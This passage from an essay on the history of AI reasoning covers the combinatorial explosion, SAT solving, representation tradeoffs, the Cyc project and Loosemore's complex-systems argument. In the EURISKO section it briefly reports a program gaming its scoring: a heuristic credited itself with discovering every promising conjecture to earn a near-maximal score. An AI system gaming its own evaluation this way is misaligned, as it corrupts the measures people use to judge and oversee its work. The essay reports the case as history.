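Suppose a theorem prover can make ten different inferences at each point, and the proof it needs has 30 steps. There are 10³⁰ sequences of that length. A computer that tries a billion of them a second would need 10²¹ seconds, or about 3 × 10¹³ years, more than two thousand times the age of the universe. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps deeper in the same time. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion.

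Search guidance changes the result dramatically, because the number of choices left at each step is multiplied by itself 30 times.

| Choices left at each step | Sequences of 30 steps | Time at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10³⁰ | 3 × 10¹³ years |
| 3 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 2.4 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1 second |
| 1.5 on average | 190,000 | 0.2 milliseconds |

The calculation is crude. A real prover keeps the formulas it derives, so it does not have to repeat work when two sequences contain the same steps in a different order. But each new formula allows further inferences, so the number of choices grows during the search.

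Longer proofs need much better guidance. With an average of 1.5 choices per step, a 300-step proof is one of about 7 × 10⁵² sequences. To search them all in a second, the average would have to fall to about 1.07. Splitting the proof into ten lemmas of 30 steps reduces the work to ten searches of 190,000 sequences each, but a person or program must first find the right lemmas.

The *Lighthill Report* (1973) blamed the combinatorial explosion for much of AI's disappointing record. James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, wrote it for Britain's Science Research Council after two months of reading and talking to researchers. People had hoped to prove theorems by programming methods that logicians had shown to be complete, but the explosion had cancelled out every increase in computer power. Lighthill thought that only "heuristic" programs had worked, by which he meant programs that store a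 large amount of human experience with one type of problem. He considered this a serious setback for the more ambitious forms of AI, because people supply much of such a program's intelligence. British academics and funders lost confidence in the field for almost a decade.

McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, replied that researchers had always known about the explosion, and that "heuristic" normally means any device for reducing it. He admitted some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving. He also argued that how to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. For example, chess seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". Both people and machines must also pick out the relevant information and divide a problem into parts they can think about separately.

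Lighthill and McCarthy agreed that unguided search is hopeless. The dispute is about where the guidance comes from. If a few general rules are enough, a designer can write them down and the prover stays simple. If every subject needs its own stock of human experience, someone has to supply that knowledge too. If only training can produce the guidance, the prover needs a complex trained component.

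### What theorists have proved

Propositional logic has no quantifiers, only letters that stand for whole statements and connectives that join them. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to find out whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to the letters makes a given formula true. A formula with n letters has 2ⁿ possible assignments. Finding one that makes the formula true may take a long time, but checking it is quick. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete (editor's letter, Communications of the ACM, 2014), which means that a polynomial-time method for SAT would yield one for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open, though most researchers expect that none exists.

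Proving a deduction valid means showing that a formula is unsatisfiable, because a conclusion follows exactly when no assignment makes the premises true and the conclusion false. A satisfying assignment is a short certificate that a formula is satisfiable. The computer scientist James Worrell asks in his lecture notes whether unsatisfiable formulas always have similarly short certificates of unsatisfiability, and considers resolution proofs as a candidate.

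Resolution provers fail on large versions of a very simple problem. If three pigeons sit in two holes, at least two of them share a hole. To write this in logic, let p₁₂ mean that pigeon 1 is in hole 2, and so on. Three clauses put each pigeon in some hole, such as p₁₁ ∨ p₁₂, and six clauses forbid sharing, such as ¬p₁₁ ∨ ¬p₂₁. The nine clauses cannot all be true. For 101 pigeons and 100 holes there are about half a million clauses, which a computer can easily store. But Haken (1985) proved in *The intractability of resolution* that the shortest resolution proofs for these formulas grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. Search guidance cannot help, because no short resolution proof exists.

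People solve the problem by counting, but the resolution prover has no formulas about numbers of pigeons, only about particular pigeons in particular holes. Haken noted that the proofs become polynomial in length in extended resolution, which also allows a program to introduce new letters as abbreviations. For example, q₁₂ can mean "pigeon 1 is in hole 2, or pigeon 1 is in the last hole and the last pigeon is in hole 2." Such letters describe the arrangement after removing the last pigeon and the last hole, and moving any pigeon that was in that hole to the last pigeon's old hole. They satisfy the same kind of clauses with one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole, so repeating the step reduces the problem to two pigeons in one hole. The right definitions make the problem easy, but a program that can define its own letters has an unlimited number of definitions to try.

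First-order logic is harder still. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can correctly decide, for every first-order formula, whether it follows from given premises. The problem is semi-decidable, which means that provers can confirm every conclusion that follows, but no improvement can remove the risk that they will search forever on one that doesn't. Nor can anyone calculate a limit on the length of a statement's shortest proof from the length of the statement, because a program could then settle the question by trying every proof up to that limit. So when a prover has run for a year without success, there is no general way to know whether it is about to finish.

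A program may still take too long on problems it can always decide. Dean and Naibo's *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* gives the example of Presburger arithmetic, which covers addition of whole numbers but not multiplication. Logicians have had a decision method for it since the 1920s. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that any such method takes time that grows faster than exponentially on some formulas. In a 1974 address on obstacles to AI, Rabin suggested that the shortest proof of even a rather short sentence would very often be "impractically long".

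The philosophers Dean and Naibo use such results to argue that AI will not make it easy to settle significant open questions in mathematics. They reason that finding proofs amounts to deciding which statements are provable, which is very hard in general. The argument's weak point is that the theorems are about infinite classes of statements, while mathematicians want to settle particular ones. Dean and Naibo acknowledge this, and concede that enough successes could make their argument obsolete. Their leading examples of significant questions were the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, which AI agents had found, as Live Science reported. The hardness theorems still hold, but they are a poor guide to which questions AI cannot settle.

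### The price of leaving things unsaid

A designer can make inference faster by choosing a weaker language. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, argued that there is always a tradeoff between how much a language can express and how fast a program can reason in it. In their view, first-order logic is powerful largely because it lets a person leave things unsaid, such as which of two departments offers a course. An ordinary database cannot store an either-or fact like this, so a program can find out how many courses a department offers just by counting rows. Each either-or fact can double the number of cases to consider. Brachman and Levesque (2005) note in lecture slides that 30 such facts can give about a billion cases.

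Even a small extension to a logical language can make reasoning in it much harder. Levesque and Brachman studied a simple language for describing types of things, such as "person whose every friend is a doctor", and asked how hard it is to decide whether everything that fits one description must also fit another. They gave a method for the basic language that takes about n² steps for descriptions of length n. They then added an operator that narrows a relation, for instance from "friend" to "male friend". The language still had no "or" or "not", but they showed how to translate any question of propositional deduction into it, so a fast method for comparing descriptions would also provide a fast method for deduction. In *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (1984), they had described the amount of computation needed as "perilously sensitive" to small changes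 in the language.

Whether slow proof search matters depends on how long the user can wait. A mathematician with an open problem can let a prover run for months and redirect it if it seems stuck. A robot that needs to know whether it is raining, or where its umbrella is, cannot act until it has the answer. Levesque and Brachman accepted that the robot might do all right on average, but nobody seemed able to say what an average case was. They also considered a time limit, after which the program answers "unknown." This guarantees a reply, but the designer can no longer say exactly which questions the program will answer. They preferred to restrict the language, because users then at least know what they are giving up.

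Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, argued that restricting the language in this way went too far. They had worked with NIKL, a restricted system, and found that it could not express many important concepts. Users of such systems had to invent their own ways of storing what the language excluded, which brought back the slow reasoning outside the system. Doyle and Patil recommended keeping the full language, accepting incomplete answers and weighing the computation each inference takes against its likely benefit. They seem to me right in principle about a general mind, which ought to be able to remember being told that the keys are in the kitchen or the car.

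People seem to have trouble using many either-or statements. Levesque and Brachman observed that readers of a geography book can easily handle only a few, and that people reason with very incomplete knowledge only by switching to a way of thinking suited to logic puzzles.

### Solvers that usually finish

Worst cases may be rare, and SAT is the best evidence that they often are. In the early 1990s the leading programs for SAT guessed a value for one letter, worked out the consequences, and went back to try the other value if they reached a contradiction. In the late 1990s researchers added clause learning. When a set of guesses leads to a contradiction, the solver works out which guesses were responsible and records a clause that forbids the combination. If guessing that A and C are both true caused the contradiction, it adds ¬A ∨ ¬C and never tries the pair again, whatever it has guessed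 about thousands of other letters. According to *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023), a breakthrough around 2000 improved practical solving by orders of magnitude.

Faster computers explain only part of this. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old and new solvers on computers from 1999 and 2019, allowing 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. A solver from 1996 solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one. A solver from 2016 solved 106 on the old computer and 188 on the new one. Some older solvers gained more from the new hardware, including one from 2003 that went from 37 to 93. Overall, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider found that better methods had contributed at least as much as better machines.

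Some researchers have said that there was no major breakthrough in the two decades after that. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, tested this by running winning solvers from 30 years of competitions on identical hardware. Newer solvers generally did better on all six sets of problems. Progress was slow in most years, with a jump every three to five years. Biere and colleagues warn that they compete in or organise the contests, and that developers tune their solvers on past problems.

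*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best sequential solver handled 327 of 400 problems, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. A solver got credit for an "unsatisfiable" answer only if a separate program could check its proof. *Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026) reports that the best sequential solver in 2026 handled 276 problems, the best on 32 processor cores handled 300 within 1,000 seconds each, and one on 800 cores handled 301 within 200 seconds each. The problems change from year to year, so the 2025 and 2026 figures are not directly comparable. The 800-core system had five times as much total computing per problem as the 32-core system and solved one more. The 2026 winners used symmetry breaking, which excludes cases that differ only by swapping interchangeable things. The pigeons in the pigeonhole problem are interchangeable, so symmetry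 breaking is one way around Haken's result.

Industry also uses solvers routinely. Whalen reports in *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* that Amazon uses them more than a billion times a day, for example to check customers' security policies.

*An upper bound of 60 for the Ramsey number R(3,3,3,3)* (2026) proves that if 60 points are each joined to every other by a line in one of four colours, some triangle must have all three sides the same colour. There are about 10¹⁰⁶⁵ ways to colour the 1,770 lines. Mathematical arguments reduced the problem to 296,081 formulas, and a solver took about 872 hours of processor time on a single Apple computer to show that none of them is satisfiable. A second solver confirmed every answer in 1,536 hours.

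Other proofs have been much larger. In 2016 a solver proved that every way of colouring the whole numbers red and blue gives some three numbers with a² + b² = c² the same colour. The proof takes up about 200 terabytes, according to *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025), and a later proof about sums took up 2 petabytes. *Verified Certificates via SAT and Computer Algebra Systems* (2025) reports that the 2016 computation took two days on 800 cores. Splitting the problem into cases cut the total work from 2,125 processor-days to 1,600.

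### From colourings to kitchens

This success is hard to transfer to everyday knowledge. Propositional solvers cannot use rules with variables, so a program must first copy each rule for every combination of objects. Premise 5 about the mug has two variables, so with a million objects in the knowledge base it becomes 10¹² clauses. First-order provers avoid the copying by filling in variables only when needed, but their search is not guaranteed to end. They can still use SAT solving. *SAT in Saturation* (Kovács, 2026) describes how the first-order prover Vampire uses it to detect clauses that a more general clause makes redundant. This speeds up the work on each clause but does not determine which inference to try next.

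Search also takes longer as the number of premises grows. If a knowledge base contains ten million formulas and only one in 100,000 applies at a given point, there are still 100 possible inferences. McCarthy's airport argument took about eight steps, so there would be 100⁸ = 10¹⁶ sequences, which would take 116 days to check at a billion a second. Everyday arguments are short, so guidance that left three choices at each step would reduce the number to 6,561. But the guidance would have to pick out what is relevant from the whole knowledge base, which is what Bar-Hillel had asked about. In the Ramsey problem, mathematicians had already chosen every clause for its relevance. Doyle and Patil noted that even a running time proportional to the size of a very large knowledge base could be a burden.

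Solvers are also unpredictable. *Towards Performance Interfaces for SMT Solvers* (Candea, Cebeci and Pit-Claudel, 2024) describes solvers for a richer language that run out of time on seemingly easy questions after someone reorders the premises or renames a variable. *SATisfying the High School Identities but not Wilkie's Identity* (2026) reports a search for small algebras with certain properties. A leading single-threaded solver had not finished the 11-element case after four days, although parallel solvers did. A mathematician can rent more processors, but that is little use to a robot that has to act quickly. None of these results shows that provers can answer open-ended questions over millions of everyday premises. Cyc's inference engine is the longest-running attempt to do so.

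### Limits that apply to every design

The hardness theorems apply to any system that tries to solve the same problems, whether or not it uses logic. Levesque and Brachman stressed that the difficulty belongs to the problem, not to any particular algorithm, and that storing the knowledge in English would not remove it if the English sentences could express the same things. People cannot quickly and correctly answer every question of propositional deduction, however large, and a neural network that could would be as astonishing as a conventional program that could.

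A neural network can produce an answer in a fixed time, but the answer may be wrong. A prover with a time limit is still sound but no longer complete, so it may return "unknown" even when a proof exists. How useful it would be to a general mind depends on how often it returns "unknown", which depends on how well its search is guided.

Through clause learning, a SAT solver gets guidance for its search from contradictions in the problem itself, without any human experience of security policies or coloured triangles. Lighthill was therefore too pessimistic in thinking that only stored human knowledge could control the combinatorial explosion. But a solver also needs rules for which letter to guess next, which clauses to forget and when to start again, and developers test these rules largely by trying them on past competition problems. Fichte and colleagues acknowledge that no good theory explains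 the rules' practical effects.

AI systems can now do this trial and error too. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), agents based on language models repeatedly rewrote five solvers from the 2024 competition, using only that year's problems for feedback. The resulting solvers beat the human-designed winners of 2025. A rule for choosing the next letter may be only a few lines long, but it is a complex addition if nobody can work out its effect without running it, even in a program that reaches its conclusions by strict logic.

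## Whether common knowledge can be written down as formulas

The knowledge claim has had one very large test. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started a project called Cyc to write down as formulas the things that everyone knows but rarely says. Hayes had proposed doing this for everyday physics, but Lenat wanted to cover all everyday knowledge. Against Hayes's advice, he also had a program that used the formulas from the start. A company, Cycorp, took over the project in 1995 and still runs it.

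### Two programs that ran out of ideas

Lenat came to Cyc from research on machine learning. For his doctorate in 1976 he wrote AM, a program that looked for interesting concepts in mathematics. He gave it 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was that if a concept has very few examples, a slightly less restrictive one may be worth examining. AM kept a list of possible tasks, scored each for how promising it was, and always did the one with the highest score. It produced the whole numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lenat watched the runs and named the concepts he recognised. After a while the scores fell, and AM produced little except trivial arithmetic.

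Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, thought AM had stalled because it could not discover new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. Lenat estimated that a typical discovery drew on about two dozen heuristics, and that a typical heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries. If so, the number of discoveries can only be about as large as the number of heuristics. He and Brown also saw how much AM depended on Lisp, the language McCarthy had planned to use for the advice taker. A small change to a short Lisp function often gave another meaningful mathematical function, but a small change to a heuristic written in Lisp almost always gave nonsense. McCarthy had earlier made the same complaint about altering programs at random.

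To fix this, Lenat built a successor to AM, described in *EURISKO*, that used a language designed for heuristics and searched for new heuristics as well as new concepts. In 1981 it helped him win a tournament of the space-battle game Traveller with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, when a typical opponent had about 20. Lenat put his own share of the credit at 60%. The program also found ways to cheat. One of its heuristics earned almost the highest possible score by listing itself as a discoverer of every promising conjecture. EURISKO eventually stopped making discoveries as well, because it had only a limited stock of rules for finding heuristics. Haase (1987) noted in *Discovery Systems* that AM's early promise had not led to a generation of automated super-mathematicians.

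Lenat concluded that people keep having ideas because they can draw analogies from an enormous stock of ordinary knowledge. A doctor, for instance, can think of surrounding an infection the way an army surrounds a town. Lenat thought a program would need a similar stock before it could learn much by itself. This is plausible, but he inferred it from two programs whose code he did not publish, so other researchers could not check what the programs had run out of.

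### From a wet horse to a formula

According to *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016), the project's first plan was to encode 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, together with the background knowledge a reader needs to understand them. Lenat's staff soon concentrated on the background knowledge, because an encyclopedia leaves out what everyone already knows.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) explains how the ontologists, the people who write Cyc's formulas, found that background. They looked in pieces of text for places where the writer relied on the reader to work something out. For example, when reading that someone led a horse into a barn while "its head" was still wet, the reader works out that "its" means the horse's, though it would mean the barn's if the wet thing were "its roof". The ontologist notes that horses have heads and barns don't,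 then generalises as far as the statement stays normally true, perhaps to "animals have heads". The ontologist also adds formulas saying that a thing with a head normally has only one, that two horses don't share a head, and that a horse keeps the same head all its life.

Generalising rules saves a lot of work. An ontologist can generalise "different horses don't share a leg" to "different physical objects don't share physical parts", but no further, because different objects may share a price or a country of origin. Telling 10,000 kinds of living things apart pair by pair would take about 50 million rules. Cycorp's staff instead linked Cyc to the biological classification and added a single rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one falls within the other.

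The formulas are in a language called CycL, which contains all of first-order logic and also allows formulas about other formulas. Cycorp's example is "Casey believes Lara examined the patient", which is hard to store in a simple table of facts. In the notation of the mug example, one of Cyc's rules is ∀x ∀y (Person(x) ∧ Parent(x, y) → Loves(x, y)), or "people love their children". Like nearly everything in Cyc, this rule holds only by default, and ontologists can add exceptions to it and exceptions to those exceptions.

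Every formula also belongs to a context, which Cycorp calls a microtheory. The formulas in a context share assumptions, such as that the year is 2023, so that no formula has to repeat them. When asked for the names of Jedi, Cyc returns several in the *Star Wars* context and none in the real-world context, and the two answers don't conflict. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts. When a new formula contradicts an old one, a software tool alerts the ontologist, who usually finds that the two belong in different contexts.

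This is close to the many small, individually consistent theories that Hewitt recommended when he argued against McDermott. Cyc is good evidence that designers can organise knowledge that way on a large scale. But Davis cites researchers who found that the hierarchy of contexts was 50 levels deep in places, and he asks whether anyone had intended that. The researchers also reported that a trained ontologist could easily need several minutes to choose the right context for a formula.

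### Is the parent smiling?

Lenat and Marcus illustrate inference in Cyc with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. The question is whether the person is smiling. Nothing in the description mentions a smile, so the answer has to come from general knowledge:

1. A person's daughter is one of their children.
2. People love their children.
3. Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
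4. Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
5. Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
6. People smile when something makes them happy.

The program works backwards from the denial of the query, as in the mug example. Rules 1 and 2 imply that people love their daughters, and together with the description, this implies that the person loves this daughter. The proof takes about six more steps. The program can then print all the steps in reply to "why?"

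Lenat and Marcus put "theorem proving" in quotation marks here because the steps are valid but the premises are only usually true. The uncertainty adds up. If each of the six rules held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold together 74% of the time. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. A hundred independent rules that each held 99% of the time would all hold together only 37% of the time. The actual risk of a false conclusion is lower, because many steps have no exceptions and a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it fails. Still, a former employee recalled in an online discussion that when Cycorp tried attaching probabilities to formulas, nobody felt confident about the numbers, and long chains made almost every conclusion look doubtful.

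Cyc instead collects the arguments for and against each possible answer and uses further rules to choose between them. These rules favor a more specific argument over a more general one. Suppose Cyc is told that most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, that most people in Vitoria speak Basque at home, and that Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. It then concludes that Fred speaks Basque at home. But most people in Vitoria actually speak Spanish at home, so the rule has favored an argument with a false premise over one with a true premise. The method depends on its premises as heavily as ordinary deduction does.

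### Eleven hundred shortcuts

A general theorem prover working with millions of formulas faces a severe combinatorial explosion. Most designers had responded by choosing a less expressive language, as Levesque and Brachman advised. Lenat kept the expressive language but used several methods of inference instead of one. According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc stores each formula in CycL and may also store it in other forms, each suited to a special-purpose reasoner that is much faster than general theorem proving when it applies.

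One of these reasoners handles relations that form chains, such as "is located in". To prove that Austin is in the Milky Way, a general prover might have to work through dozens of links, from city to state to country and so on. The special reasoner has already stored every pair that such chains connect, so it looks up the answer in one step. Another solves sets of linear equations, and a much narrower one balances chemical equations. When a query comes in, Cyc uses the most efficient reasoner that can make progress on it. Cyc then considers all of them again for the simpler problem that remains, and repeats this until it has an answer or time runs out.

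Cyc had 20 such reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 in 2023. Many came from customers' projects. When Cyc gave right answers too slowly, the staff showed its chain of reasoning to human experts and asked how they reached the answer with less work. The staff often turned the reply into a new reasoner. Lighthill had predicted something like this in 1973, when he wrote that only stored human experience with one type of problem could hold back the combinatorial explosion.

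Cyc still had a general theorem prover, using resolution, as a last resort. The staff found that more than a million queries in a row had reached the prover and every one had timed out, and that this had been going on for decades. Lenat wrote in a 2023 footnote that "about one decade ago" they "quietly turned the general theorem prover off". The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

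This is the most damaging evidence against the inference claim in its general form, and it comes from the claim's most persistent supporter. But the prover received only queries that every special reasoner had failed to answer, and many of them may have had no proof. Lenat also doesn't say how long the prover could run before it timed out. And Cyc still relies on deduction, since a reasoner that looks up stored chains reaches conclusions that follow from the formulas. The hope that one general procedure could reason with everyday knowledge did fail, and Cycorp had to supply both the knowledge and, type by type, the methods for using it.

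The former employee thought even this description was generous. The employee said that much of Cyc's output in customer projects came from hand-made algorithms that programmers had added to meet a deadline, and that Lenat was sometimes puzzled that things he expected Cyc to derive were hard to derive. The account is anonymous but not simply hostile, since the same person also credited Cycorp with genuine technical advances in its inference engine. The account is also consistent with the published growth from 20 reasoners to 1,100.

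### Priming the pump

Lenat compared the project to priming a pump. People would enter knowledge by hand until Cyc had enough to understand ordinary text. It would then learn by reading, and later by running its own experiments. Yuxi Liu's *Cyc*, a critical history published online in 2025, collects the dates that Lenat and his colleagues gave for these stages.

| Year | Formulas entered so far | Expectation |
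|---|---|---|
| 1991 | about 1 million | learning more easily by reading from 1994 or 1995, at about 10 million facts |
| 1995 | about 1 million, re-entered in a new language | learning by reading and discovery within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | as much knowledge as a typical person by 2007, at 100 million; everything humanity knows by 2011 |
| 2015 | 15 million | pump 95% primed |

The growth expected in 2001 was to come from members of the public adding formulas over the internet. In the MIT Technology Review article *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat spoke of "the doneness of Cyc" and said that most of what remained to be added was specialist knowledge.

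By Liu's count, the knowledge base reached about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build, or roughly $7 and eight minutes of work per assertion. It grew steadily, doubling about every six years, and at that rate Cyc would pass 100 million assertions around 2032. The expected take-off never came, and in 2023 Lenat and Marcus wrote that a person still checked every formula before it was added.

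The obstacle was getting Cyc to read English. Cyc can turn CycL into stiff but readable English with templates, but translating English into CycL is much harder, because the program has to work out things the text leaves unclear, such as whose head is wet. In 2006 Cycorp's staff reported on a program that searched English text for new facts, translated them and checked them against the knowledge base. Reviewers judged about half the resulting sentences correct. Lenat had expected translation to improve as the stock of common knowledge grew. By his own estimate the stock was nearly sufficient in 2015, but Cyc still didn't begin to read for itself. Either the estimate was badly wrong or Cyc needed something other than more knowledge, and nobody had an independent way of telling which.

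### Who or what was to blame

A programmer who had spent two summers at Cycorp as a teenager blamed logic itself, because a chain of deductions with one wrong step yields nothing, while a person whose information is slightly off still gives only slightly worse answers. Missing facts can be hard to foresee. Cyc once derived that a bronze statue would still be a statue after melting into slag. The staff had entered the fact that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but nobody had thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape. One more formula fixes this, but someone has to notice the mistake first.

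Formulas may also be unsuited to some of what people know. Lenat and Marcus admit that even English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener, and CycL could hardly do better. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) adds the problem of ambiguity. It points out that a bottle contains wine in a different sense than wine contains alcohol, and that people use context to tell such senses apart, but existing formal theories have no similar mechanism. Still, the reported failures mostly involve formulas that nobody had entered or inferences that took too long. There is little sign of everyday statements that CycL could not express.

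Progress was slow because people entered Cyc's formulas by hand. Cycorp couldn't fix this by hiring, because its experiments with larger teams usually reduced the total output. The staff still entered tens of millions of formulas, so slow entry doesn't fully explain why Cyc fell short. The deeper problem was that Cyc had no other reliable source of knowledge. The former employee who described the hand-made algorithms summed up the plan as adding common sense by hand, then an unspecified step, then AGI. EURISKO could at least invent new heuristics, but Cyc never reached the stage at which it was supposed to make discoveries.

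Others point to secrecy. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls Cyc's reception outside Cycorp "lukewarm" and suggests its closed system as a possible reason. Cycorp did release parts of Cyc. The last public version, OpenCyc 4.0 of 2012, had 239,000 concepts and about 2 million facts, which Davis describes as mostly taxonomic, meaning that they sort things into categories. A version for researchers had about 5 million facts. Cycorp withdrew the public version in 2017. Secrecy would explain why so few outsiders built on Cyc, but not why Cyc failed to learn inside Cycorp, where the staff had all of it.

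The lack of public tests prevents anyone from settling the other questions. Ernest Davis, who wrote the theory of pouring liquids, sympathised with the project's aims but reported in 2016 that AI researchers generally saw Cyc as "a very elaborate failure". He thought it unusually difficult to evaluate. Since people wrote the formulas by hand, nearly all of them are presumably true. How much of everyday knowledge they cover matters more, but no one has a list of everyday knowledge to compare them with. Unlike a translation program, Cyc also had no single task, and outsiders could hardly test it without Cycorp's help. Davis asked the company to publish a good collection of examples, or to design a task at which Cyc would do especially well.

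A set of questions generated from Cyc did appear later. Davis (2020), in *Question templates in the CycIC training set*, found that 247 of them followed one pattern, asking whether something would be damaged when it hit concrete, as in the earlier example of the broken mug. He thought the questions mostly revealed a huge taxonomy and "a random collection of inference techniques". The former intern remembered that Cyc's results on tests such as the SAT, the American college entrance exam, seemed to be levelling off far below human performance. Scores published over the years would have been much better evidence than Davis's analysis or the intern's recollection.

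I find two explanations for the failure best supported, because Lenat himself documented the facts behind them. The first is that general inference was too slow to use, and the second is that the formulas never stopped depending on people. Secrecy and the lack of tests made the failure harder to diagnose but did not cause it.

### An obituary and a defence

Liu calls the essay an obituary and concludes that Cyc "has failed to reach intellectual maturity, and may never", and that there is still no evidence of general intelligence. This is hard to dispute as a judgment on Lenat's predictions. Liu also argues that Cyc's known commercial uses were ordinary database and expert-system work of the kind large software companies also sell.

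In their 2023 defence, Lenat and Marcus list sixteen abilities that a trustworthy general AI needs, such as explaining its answers, revising its beliefs and reasoning about what other people think, and describe how Cyc provides several of them. Their best example is a medical project with the Cleveland Clinic. Statistical analysis had linked genetic mutations to diseases, but many of the links were spurious. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could account for each link. One chain ran from a mutation through a protein and a chemical reaction to early osteoporosis, and implied that the patient would also have slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could look up. Cyc could check a proposed link exponentially faster than it could come up with causal chains unprompted.

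These two assessments conflict less than one might expect. Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc's knowledge is often too narrow or shallow, that its English is often too poor and that it is often too slow. They recommend combining it with a language model. Their examples of language models' mistakes are from 2023 and are no longer a fair guide to current models. Marcus's epitaph for Lenat, quoted in PlanetKR's *Douglas B. Lenat*, was that he "never completely succeeded."

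The main disagreement is over how useful the existing knowledge base is. Lenat said in 2019 that the Cleveland work had required 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's queries were already in the knowledge base. If that is right, general knowledge does carry over between subjects, as he had always maintained. Customers have also kept paying. MIT Technology Review describes a case in which Cyc flagged possible insider dealing because an old organisational chart placed two people at neighbouring desks, and people who sit next to each other know each other. The former employee suspected that some clients could have got most of the benefit from simpler tools. Without published comparisons, we cannot tell how often that was true.

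Cycorp now markets Cyc as a business product for running hospitals and supply chains. Ramanathan Guha worked on Cyc in its early years and later joined Google. He told Stanford Magazine, in *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, that techniques that grew out of the project, such as representing context and reasoning at scale, have affected most people's lives.

### Letting a machine write the formulas

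If dependence on people was the main weakness, the obvious remedy is to automate the writing. Researchers had some success with this before language models. In 2009 a group used simple programs to propose facts from Wikipedia, and Cyc rejected those that conflicted with what it already contained. This enlarged the common-sense part of Cyc's research version by about 30%.

Language models can propose far more. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to translate into CycL the question of whether you touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The result looked right at first glance, but several predicates were wrong, the word "you" was missing, and the formula had the date touching the object. Lenat and Marcus still thought that repairing such a formula might be easier for Cyc than starting from the English. They proposed a loop in which a language model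 translates a sentence, Cyc corrects the translation and tests whether it can already prove or disprove the result, and the model trains on Cyc's own formulas paired with their English versions.

A current model would make fewer mistakes of this kind. But even with better translation, the test for contradictions catches only errors about matters that the knowledge base already covers. If nobody has entered the usual size of a mug, the statement that most mugs hold two litres will pass.

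The work is still at an early stage. Chaudhri and colleagues, who met at a 2025 workshop of more than 50 researchers, call the use of language models to write foundational knowledge "under-explored". They want an open successor to Cyc, made of modules that an engineer can install as easily as a software library. They would accept knowledge written in unambiguous English as well as in formulas. In March 2026 a developer at Permion said the company's goals were similar to Cyc's, but that its knowledge comes from language models and the web, while symbolic methods do the reasoning.

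Both plans shift human labour from writing formulas to checking them. An error rate of 1% in a knowledge base the size of Cyc would mean 300,000 false premises, and a sound inference engine would draw conclusions from them just as it would from the true ones.

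## The argument that intelligence is a complex system

Missing formulas and slow inference are ordinary engineering problems, and Cyc's supporters could hope that more work would solve them. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who later worked at Wells College in New York State, thought that AI's long record of stalled projects had a deeper cause. In *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology* (2007) he attacked the design claim, the view that engineers can work out a mind's mechanisms by analysis. His argument runs roughly as follows:

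1. In some systems, nobody can derive the overall behaviour from the local rules that the parts follow.
2. Every serious design for a mind contains the kind of mechanism that produces such systems.
3. So researchers who start from the behaviour they want and reason back to the local rules will fail.
4. Their failure will look like ordinary slow progress, so they will not recognise its cause.

Loosemore did not conclude that AGI is impossible. He wanted researchers to build and test large numbers of systems to find out which mechanisms produce intelligence. He thought they would do best to keep their designs close to the human mind, because evolution had already produced mechanisms that work.

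### Five cells on a grid

Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, illustrated premise 1 with John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose cells are either living or dead. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change together at each step, according to the same local rule. In the Game of Life, each cell has eight neighbours. A living cell survives a step if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead.

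Suppose the only living cells are five in the shape of a plus sign. The centre has four living neighbours, so it dies. Each arm has three and survives. Each of the four empty corners also has three and comes to life, which leaves a ring of eight cells. After six steps there are four separate bars of three cells, which flip between horizontal and vertical forever.

Other five-cell patterns end quite differently. An article on the website Resilience shows one that dies out after three steps, another that stops changing after five, and a "methuselah", a small pattern that keeps changing for a long time. The most famous methuselah is the R-pentomino. Nothing about its five starting cells suggests that it will take 1,103 steps to settle down, or that it will send off six gliders (small shapes that move diagonally across the grid) along the way.

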